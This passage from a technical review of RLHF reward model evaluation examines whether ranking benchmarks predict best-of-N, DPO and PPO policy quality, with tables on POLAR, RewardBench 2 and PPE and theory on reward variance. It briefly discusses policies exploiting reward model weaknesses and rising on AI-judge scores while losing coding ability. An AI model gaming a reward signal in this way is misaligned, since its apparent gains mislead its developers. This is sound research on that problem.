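| WorldPM-72B | 41.2 | 38.8 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 53.7 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 50.2 | 52.6 | 60.1 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| POLAR-7B | 72.3 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 63.3 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy model, training with InternLM2-Reward-20B gave the highest AlpacaEval score but lowered the Arena-Hard score. With InternLM3-8B, WorldPM-72B came first on AlpacaEval but was almost 10 points behind both POLAR models on Arena-Hard. Across all seven reward models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.93 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.57 for InternLM3-8B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B (again calculated from the published scores). AlpacaEval's tendency to favour long answers may explain part of the disagreement.

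A policy can also score higher with an AI judge while getting worse at other tasks. With InternLM2-Reward-20B as the reward model, Llama's AlpacaEval score more than doubled, but its average on two coding benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 58.6. The GRAM papers report win rates only on AlpacaEval, which would not show such a loss.

### Equal ranking accuracy, different policies

Dou and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy. They gave POLAR the best of three answers as the reference and tested whether it preferred the second-best answer to the third. POLAR-1.8B averaged 74.0%, compared with 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B and 66.7% for InternLM2-Reward-20B.

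Gaps in ranking accuracy did not match gaps in policy quality. The Skywork model led the InternLM model by 5.7 points in ranking, but the policies trained with it were only 0.3 to 1.7 points better. POLAR-1.8B led the Skywork model by only 1.6 points in ranking, but its policies were 1.9 to 4.3 points better.

The reference answers could help explain POLAR's results. GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models wrote the references for PPO, so POLAR's scores carried information from models stronger than the policies. Dou and colleagues could have included references in the older reward models' prompts, but found that those models trained better policies without references. Imitating the references is not enough to explain POLAR's results, because supervised fine-tuning on the same references gave InternLM3-8B an average of 56.44, slightly below its starting score, compared with 63.18 after PPO with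 POLAR-7B.

To separate the causes, they trained some versions of POLAR without pre-training and others with neither pre-training nor references. All used the same human rankings and trained the same policy, InternLM3-8B.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, no pre-training or references | 63.3 | 57.60 |
| 7B, no pre-training or references | 70.8 | 59.73 |
| 1.8B, no pre-training | 72.6 | 59.45 |
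| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0 | 62.60 |
| POLAR-7B | 76.3 | 63.18 |
| 7B, no pre-training | 76.5 | 60.76 |

References improved the policy by 1.9 points with the 1.8B reward model and 1.0 with the 7B one. Pre-training added another 3.2 and 2.4.

The ranking test did not detect the benefit of pre-training at 7B. The 7B reward model without pre-training was 0.2 points more accurate than POLAR-7B, but the policy trained with it scored 2.4 points lower. It was also 2.5 points more accurate than POLAR-1.8B, but its policy scored 1.8 points lower. This is the best evidence of disagreement in the three papers, because the two 7B models have the same human labels and both use references, but it covers only one policy model. The rank correlation over all six reward models is 0.77, so the test did identify the weakest ones, but it did not order the best ones correctly.

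Dou and colleagues emphasize a different pair. They say that POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B are similar in ranking but that POLAR-7B has a significant advantage in RL. That comparison is less convincing because POLAR-7B was 2.3 points more accurate in ranking, and its policies were only about 0.6 points better on InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Only Llama showed a large gap, of 3.6 points.

### Tests by other teams

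Each of these papers claims broad gains for its own model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, say that GRAM-R² performs strongly in ranking, adaptation and RLHF. Their average scores support this against the baselines they chose, but some category scores don't. On JudgeBench's coding questions, GRAM-R² scored 61.9% and DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, scored 92.9%. Wang and colleagues left POLAR out of the ranking comparison because the benchmarks lack the reference answers it needs, and Dou and colleagues did not include GRAM. The papers therefore don't establish which of their three models would train the best policy under the same conditions.

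Outside teams have tested some older models. Dou and colleagues, who had no stake in WorldPM, found that training with it improved all four starting policies by 2.3 to 4.0 points on public benchmarks, more than any other reward model they tested except POLAR. Skywork's 8B model improved policies in both the POLAR and GRAM-R² experiments, though by less than each team's own model.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), from another team, compares off-the-shelf reward models with versions trained further as judges. It uses generative reward models and policies with 4 billion parameters, and rates the policies in Elo points, which come from pairwise comparisons. Among reward models that reason before their verdict, the further-trained version's policy peaked at 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf version's policy was at 542. Among those that give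 only a verdict, the further-trained version's policy led throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. So for the reasoning models, but not the verdict-only ones, the better reward model depended on when policy training stopped. A separate experiment trained policies with successive checkpoints of one reasoning judge and showed that the most accurate checkpoint does not always train the best policy.

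## How well do ranking benchmarks predict best-of-N and RLHF results?

When a comparison covers only five to seven reward models, one unusual model can change the correlation completely. Three teams have run studies specifically to measure how well ranking benchmarks predict downstream results. Frick and colleagues used DPO, Malik and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and PPO, and *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-N alone.

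### DPO with nine reward models

In 2024, Frick and colleagues picked nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used each to choose preference pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on answers from the trained copies and three untrained models, which gave each an Arena score. The table compares those scores with three results from PPE. The rank correlation measures how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 language models matched the voters' ranking.

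| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Correct response chosen | Rank correlation | Arena score of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | | | 1178 |
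| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the starting policy. These differences are smaller than the margin of error, so training with these reward models probably had no effect. The largest gain came from Athene-RM-70B, which raised the policy's score by 38 points, about three quarters of the gap between the starting policy and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

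Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with InternLM2-20B, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The policy trained with Nemotron, by far the largest reward model, came last. On PPE, InternLM2-7B scored one point higher than InternLM2-20B on human votes, matching the order of their policies, but lower on correctness data. Which reward model works better may depend on the policy being trained. When Dou and colleagues ran PPO with the same two reward models, the 7B model gave better results for Llama-3.1-8B but worse results for three other policies.

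Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation is 0.71 for the vote accuracies alone and 0.60 for the correctness accuracies (both calculated from the published scores in the table).

The rank correlation over 20 language models predicted almost nothing about downstream performance. Of the reward models compared, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest rank correlation and the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it did not improve. Errors on single responses can cancel out when language models are ranked, but each one adds a wrong preference to the DPO training data. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about the same data, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward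 model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge of finished models.

Frick and colleagues also measured each reward model on six categories of votes, such as coding, mathematics and pairs of similar responses. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they summarised a model by its weaker categories instead of its average. This might help because two models can be similar in some categories but differ in another. Nemotron, for example, matches InternLM2-7B on mathematics and instruction following but is 5.6 points less accurate on coding. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. In DPO, where the reward model labels the data before training begins, a simpler explanation is that it mislabels some of the data in its weak category.

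RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This may be partly because Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models that all had high RewardBench scores, and the small differences among those scores could reflect tuning to the benchmark more than quality. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that a reward model with a low RewardBench score would have trained a better policy.

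Nine models are also too few to estimate the correlation of 0.77 precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The figure depends heavily on the two Athene models, which four of PPE's nine developers had helped to build. Without those two models, the correlation between vote accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and colleagues also examined dozens of combinations of metric and category, so the best one will look better than it would on new reward models.

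PPE had another advantage over RewardBench in this experiment because its human votes came from the same source, Chatbot Arena, as 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the votes on the finished policies. PPE scores will probably predict RLHF results less well for developers whose users ask different kinds of questions.

### Best-of-N sampling

Zhou and colleagues built RMB with two test sets. One contains preference pairs. In the other, each item has one winning response and at least two losing ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. GPT-4 rated the responses, and its ratings agreed with human annotators on 75% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78% of sampled harmlessness pairs.

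To check both sets against downstream results, Zhou and colleagues had discriminative reward models choose the best of five responses to prompts from four outside benchmarks, Arena-Hard, MixEval, MixEval-Hard and AdvBench. MixEval and MixEval-Hard use questions with known answers, and AdvBench uses harmful requests. In some runs one language model wrote all five responses, and in others five small models wrote one each. The researchers then compared how the reward models ranked on RMB with how they ranked on the outside benchmarks.

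RMB's scores correlated positively with these results, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. Within RMB, the set with several losing responses per item generally correlated better than the pairs. One likely reason is that its items, like best-of-N sampling, require finding the top response.

The harder items also separate reward models more clearly. Across all the models, scores on these items were 17.5% lower on average and varied more between models. InternLM2-7B leads InternLM2-20B by 1.9 points on RMB's helpfulness pairs, but by 4.1 points when the winning response must score above every losing one. RMB also ranks the 7B version higher on harmlessness, which matches the DPO result.

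A developer also has to check the benchmark scores for the quality they need, because a reward model with a good average can still be weak on it. Among the ten best reward models on RMB, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57.

RMB's evidence is limited to best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues chose it over PPO because RL is slow and unstable, and they left out generative reward models because these require too many comparisons. Their leaderboard has eight discriminative models, so each correlation was probably computed from about that many. Choosing among five responses is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 0.8.

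Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, 113 in total. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT and had each reward model pick one. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general requests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the responses they picked.

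Among the domains of RewardBench 2, Factuality correlated most strongly with the downstream results, and Math predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of any downstream benchmark that tests those skills.

The 0.87 correlation depends partly on the policy, and Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak one. When they tried stronger policies, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more of the 16 responses were already correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. The results on different benchmarks then stopped correlating even with one another. RewardBench 2 may therefore be less useful to a developer who applies best-of-N to a strong policy.

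The other choice was to include reward models of very different quality, which raises any correlation. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues also used in PPO, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.91 with the best-of-16 results. This falls to 0.65 without the three models that were made deliberately bad by training on reversed preferences, so RewardBench 2 is better at separating good reward models from bad ones than at choosing among good ones.

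### PPO with 17 reward models

PPO gave a different result with the same 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. Nine of the reward models closely matched this setup because Malik and colleagues had built them on Tulu models and trained them on preference data that covered the PPO prompts.

The nine matched reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The weakest reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 from the strongest. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues also found in 2024 that reward models with different accuracies produced similar policies under PPO.

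The nine policy scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and repeated runs with identical settings often vary more than that in other RL experiments. Random variation alone could therefore produce these differences, so even a perfect measure of reward model quality might have failed to predict how the policies ranked.

Malik and colleagues used the best checkpoint, which hides any later decline and may have made the policies look more alike. The benchmarks may also leave little room for improvement. A policy trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, about the same as the best PPO runs.

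The three deliberately bad reward models show that a low benchmark score can still be a useful warning. They scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The worst reward model badly damaged the policy, while the next worst left it almost unchanged. No reward model scored between 41.4 and 49.8, so it is unclear exactly where the benefits level off, and that point could differ for another policy.

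### Lineage and training data

The other five reward models differed from the PPO setup in base model or training prompts, and they produced worse policies despite high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues built three of them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not the policy's base model. The other two shared the policy's base model but were trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

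Seven of the 17 reward models were trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs, on preferences in the correct direction, which makes it easier to see the effects of the base model and the data. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
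| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama improved the reward model on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16, but made it worse in PPO. With both preference collections, the responses picked by the Llama-based models scored 1.9 to 2.6 points higher, but the policies trained with them scored 4.6 to 5.9 points lower. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The Llama-based model trained on Tulu data did no better in PPO than the deliberately bad model that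 scored 41.4; both policies scored 56.4.

Malik and colleagues call this a difference in lineage, but Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The match also doesn't have to be exact, since two of the nine matched reward models used a later version of Tulu that had been through RL, and they produced policies as good as the other seven did.

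The preference data had a smaller effect on PPO, and it also affected best-of-16. The Skywork-only model in the table scored about 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the two models trained only on Tulu data, but its best-of-16 picks scored about 4 points lower and its PPO policy scored 1 to 2 points lower. Another Skywork-only model, trained for two epochs, produced a policy that scored 57.0.

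Malik and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in prompts, but the collections also differ in size, with about 270,000 pairs in Tulu's and about 80,000 in Skywork's. Tulu's also includes responses written by the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so reward models trained on it were trained partly on the policy's own style. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the Tulu policy's responses to Skywork prompts.

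The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models, all built on the same Llama model, and a single policy. Other experiments don't show the same pattern. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shared the policy's lineage but did not improve the policy, while the unrelated InternLM2-7B raised the policy's score by 26 points. In Dou and colleagues' PPO experiments, Skywork's 8B reward model improved a Llama policy by 1.9 points and a Qwen policy by 2.1. A reward model from another lineage can work well, and the size of the penalty for mismatched lineage probably depends on the training setup.

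Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage instead of downloading the leading model. This should avoid the loss from a lineage mismatch. It may not help much beyond that, because the better recipe, which combined both collections, raised the Tulu-based model's RewardBench 2 score by 8 points or more but hardly changed the policy.

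### Do other benchmarks predict PPO better?

Malik and colleagues ran the same reward models on RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and the original RewardBench. The table gives correlations calculated from their published scores. It excludes the three deliberately bad models because including them would make every benchmark look better.

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, 14 reward models | PPO, 14 reward models | PPO, nine matched reward models |
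|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 | −0.10 |

All five benchmarks correlate positively with best-of-16 results and negatively with PPO results. The negative correlations come mainly from the five mismatched reward models, which score high on the benchmarks but produce poor policies. Among the nine matched models, no correlation is distinguishable from zero, though with only nine models a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.67 to be so. Benchmark accuracy did not reveal the mismatch, but higher accuracy did not cause the worse policies.

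PPE's human votes have the highest correlation with best-of-16, even though most of the best-of-16 prompts have checkable answers. But the correlations are computed over just 14 reward models, so the differences between 0.81, 0.85 and 0.88 mean little.

The original RewardBench is the weakest predictor of best-of-16, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result. Most of this weakness comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork collection. They scored 87 and 88 on RewardBench but were among the worst at picking responses, and without them RewardBench's correlation with best-of-16 rises from 0.43 to 0.80. RewardBench overrated them because their training data suited it. The Skywork collection draws on existing preference data and was meant to produce reward models that score high on existing benchmarks.

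Best-of-16 results predicted PPO results poorly. The correlation between the two was −0.54 across the same 14 reward models and −0.11 among the nine matched models. A tester who used best-of-16 in place of PPO to save compute would have chosen a Llama-based reward model and got one of the worst PPO policies.

### Why the method matters

Best-of-N is the method closest to a ranking test, because in both the reward model picks the best of several responses, four in RewardBench 2 and sixteen in best-of-16. Results on the two should therefore correlate strongly, provided the test prompts and responses resemble those in actual use.

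Frick and colleagues made the same kind of selection, from 16 responses per prompt, and then used DPO to train a policy on the resulting pairs. The reward model never scores the trained policy's new responses, and the sizes of the gaps between its scores have no effect, because DPO uses only the pairs. This may be why measures of overoptimization in PPE's best-of-K curves predicted the DPO results less well than accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that these measures could be more useful for RL algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

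PPO uses the reward model to score new responses throughout training, and each update changes the responses the policy produces next. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a kind of bad response that the policy produces once in 1,000 samples. A ranking test with four responses per prompt would almost never include it. In best-of-16, it would be a candidate for only 1.6% of prompts, so it can do little damage. In DPO, it would become the preferred response in about 130 of the 8,000 pairs. In PPO, the high score makes the response more likely each time the policy produces it, so it could eventually become the policy's usual answer.

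The Llama-based reward models fit this explanation. They were better than the Tulu-based ones at choosing among the starting policy's responses, and their disadvantage appeared only when PPO used their scores to change the policy. Either they misjudged the changed policy's responses, or their scores were a poor training signal even when they ranked responses correctly. Measuring ranking accuracy on responses from the trained policies would help distinguish these causes, but Malik and colleagues did not do this.

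## Why can equally accurate reward models train policies of different quality?

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart scores are and counts every misordered pair equally. Both limitations matter in RL, and the main studies of them use a gold reward model to measure true quality.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs. The reward models differed only in the share of labels that the researchers had deliberately reversed. Each reward model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy combinations.

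For each combination, Wen and colleagues measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's responses. They also optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome was the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising against the gold model. If those gains are 3 and 4 points, the outcome is 0.75.

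Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because proxies with similar accuracy often achieved quite different shares. The most accurate proxy also did not reliably produce the best PPO policy. The mean reciprocal rank of its policy was 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always came second.

These correlations all come from the same ten reward models, so they are less precise than one would expect from 90 combinations. In a later comparison of KL penalties, Wen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, although the main experiment gave 0.61 for what appears to be the same setting. A penalty weight of 0.05 raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, perhaps because accuracy predicts policy quality better when the policy stays close to its starting point.

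Reward models can also differ in ways other than reversed labels. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well when the researchers varied the amount of training data than when they varied the base model.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Suppose that a reward model's only errors are the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered. With a variance of G for the gold score and Z for the noise, the gold score rises by a share G / (G + Z) of any rise in the proxy score. Wen and colleagues calculated accuracy from the same two variances and plotted one against the other. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

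share = cos²( π × (1 − accuracy) ).

| Accuracy | Rise in gold score per point of proxy score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

If real errors behaved like this, the same gain in proxy reward would produce the same gain in quality for any two reward models with equal accuracy, so a developer would only need to know their accuracy.

The best-of-N results included outliers that the formula cannot explain. Gold scores hardly fell as optimisation increased when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but they fell noticeably under nearly all the proxies when it was trained with 15% of the labels reversed. This difference appeared even for combinations with similar accuracy. Independent normal noise cannot cause a fall, so some of the errors must depend on the response. For instance, a proxy might overrate an unusual kind of answer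 that appears only among a very large number of samples.

### Correct order, tiny gaps

A reward model can also train a policy badly without making any ranking errors. Suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, each with probability 1/3.

| Response | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best | 1 | 0.51 | 0.9 |

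Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, because it puts the middle response above the best one.

The simplest policy has one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write out how RL changes each logit:

rate of change = probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

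Model A's average score is 0.50, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.0033 and the worst response's falls at the same rate. With model B, the worst response's logit falls at 0.211, while the middle response's rises at 0.122 and the best response's at 0.089. The rate of change in true quality is the sum, over the three responses, of each logit's rate times the response's probability times the difference between its quality and the average quality. Quality rises at 0.0011 with model A and 0.05 with model B. For the same learning rate, the first step with model B improves the policy about 45 times as much.

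Model B's lead is temporary because it gives its highest score to the middle response. After enough training, the policy would produce that response every time. Average quality would rise at first, without ever exceeding 0.75, and then fall back to its starting value of 0.5. With model A, average quality would reach 1, but only after a very long time.

In best-of-two sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so model A is better immediately. The responses it picks have an average quality of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for model B.

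### The theorem on reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of both results. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but RL training with it can be arbitrarily slow. The explanation is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for the prompt, taken over the responses the policy produces. In the example, it is about 0.00007 for model A and 0.20 for model B.

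Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem puts a lower limit on the time t that the policy needs to achieve a chosen gain in average reward:

t ≥ C / V^(1/3).

The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward, and it does not depend on accuracy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is ten times higher.

The gradient sets the direction and size of each update, and it is small when the scores are close together. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher-order derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins, and the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

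The theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. C depends on the chosen gain, the penalty weight, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy's logits are to changes in its parameters. That sensitivity could increase during training and make up for low variance, but the researchers' experiments suggest that it doesn't in practice.

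The limit shows the direction in which reward variance affects training time, but it doesn't predict how long training will take. The square of the maximum response length appears in the denominator of C, so the guaranteed minimum time is very short for long responses. Because the limit is only a minimum, high variance allows fast training but doesn't ensure it, and fast training on a wrong reward doesn't improve the policy.

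A second theorem uses the simpler policy with one logit per response. For almost any two accuracy levels, one can construct a pair of reward models in which the less accurate one improves the policy much faster. In the extreme case, a reward model gives one excellent response the top score and orders nearly all the other pairs wrongly, but the policy still improves quickly because it only has to learn that one response. These reward models are artificial, so the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

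### Testing the theory

To test whether variance matters for real language models, Razin and colleagues trained a policy built on Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. Across the five, the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself (on-policy) ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public data set with responses from other models (off-policy). A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed, so it ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but had little variance.

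The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale and trained policies with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The last column of the table follows from their published rank correlations.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gold-reward gain after one epoch |
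|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the gold reward. On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the gold reward, and off-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in the gold reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

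The squeezed model provides the clearest evidence for the theory, because it has no ranking errors that could explain its slow progress. The other five are harder to interpret because their variance and on-policy accuracy decline in the same order, so both predict the order of the policies equally well. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy exists only because the squeezed model is included. Accuracy also mattered, since the squeezed model produced a larger gain than the 0% model, even though the 0% model has almost three times the variance.

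ArmoRM's unsqueezed scores had a variance of 0.256, lower than any of the five trained models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. Accurate reward models also generally reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The result therefore applies to short training runs, which are common in RLHF.

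*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported a similar pattern. Policies trained with moderately accurate reward models scored highest on separate high-accuracy models for each task, which the paper attributes to more balanced and stable training. Variance and on-policy accuracy are other possible explanations. Of the five trained reward models in the table above, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy produced the worst policy, but it also had the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. A moderately accurate reward model may therefore train a good policy for reasons unrelated to its mistakes.

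### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Because reward variance depends on which responses a policy produces, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. In the yellow leaves example, suppose one reward model gives a high score only to the pigment answer, and another only to an equally good answer that compares the leaf to a fading poster. A policy that often mentions pigments but almost never uses the comparison will improve quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. A policy with the opposite tendencies will improve more with the second. Razin and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that no single reward model is best for every starting policy, even when the policies start with the same average quality.

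They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that led to the highest gold reward differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which has the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

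This could help explain why the better of two InternLM2 reward models depended on the policy in Dou and colleagues' experiments. It might also contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found. A tester can measure the variance without any labels or training by sampling several responses per training prompt from the starting policy and scoring them.

### Does normalising the rewards solve the problem?

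Low variance sounds like a problem of scale that a developer could fix by multiplying the scores. The example with models A and B shows when this works. For equally likely responses, the first-step improvement is proportional to

standard deviation of the scores × correlation between scores and true quality.

Model A has a standard deviation of 0.008 and a correlation of 1, while model B has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.82. GRPO divides by the standard deviation for each prompt, which removes its effect. Quality then rises at 0.136 with model A and 0.111 with model B, so the 45-fold difference disappears and the perfectly accurate model is slightly ahead.

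Dividing all rewards by one common number doesn't have this effect. In the GRAM experiments, for instance, Wang and colleagues standardised rewards with statistics from the previous 1,000 scores across many prompts. If model A's scores vary widely between prompts but differ by only 0.01 within this one, the prompt still contributes almost nothing to training. Razin and colleagues' common scale also left such differences in place. In preliminary experiments, they also multiplied the rewards by a constant, which did not change the trends. They warn that when the true gradient is tiny, a sampled estimate of it may be mostly noise, which scaling amplifies too.

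Under GRPO, small gaps between scores matter mainly when they are unreliable, because GRPO's division can amplify noise in the scores. Suppose irrelevant details of wording add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. In large groups, model A's rate under GRPO falls to about 0.022, while model B's stays near 0.11. Model A, no longer perfectly accurate, would order about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for model B, so an accuracy test on the policy's own responses would reveal the problem.

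Razin and colleagues say that the implications of their theory also hold for sample-based methods such as GRPO. The GRPO runs they describe compare public reward models across policies, which supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy. The runs don't test whether training under GRPO is still slow with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores are close together. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes a fixed reward for each response, while GRPO rescales rewards as the policy changes. A year later, Shang and colleagues also analyse RL without this rescaling and conclude that a reward's effect depends heavily on the learning algorithm. The strongest claim, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, is therefore proven only for rewards without per-prompt normalisation.

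### Where the errors are

Normalisation cannot correct a wrong order, and some wrong orders do far more damage than others. Another model, C, scores the worst response 0.1, the middle one 0 and the best one 1. Like model B, it gets one of the three pairs wrong. It also has the same reward variance and produces the same first-step improvement of 0.05, with or without GRPO's division. But after long training, the policy trained with model C always gives the best response, while the one trained with model B always gives the middle one. Model C's mistake does less damage because it concerns two responses that the policy soon stops producing.

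Shang and colleagues classify such errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. An error is usually benign if the misscored response still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response rarer anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even be beneficial. Suppose the starting policy gives the worst response with probability 0.40, the middle one with 0.55 and the best one with 0.05. If the scores equal true quality, the middle response's logit rises almost three times as fast as the best one's (0.096 against 0.034) because the policy produces it more often. The researchers prove that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response in this way for an arbitrarily long time. With model C's scores, the middle response's logit instead falls at 0.050 and the best one's rises at 0.046. The researchers used this classification to design versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors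 by their harm.

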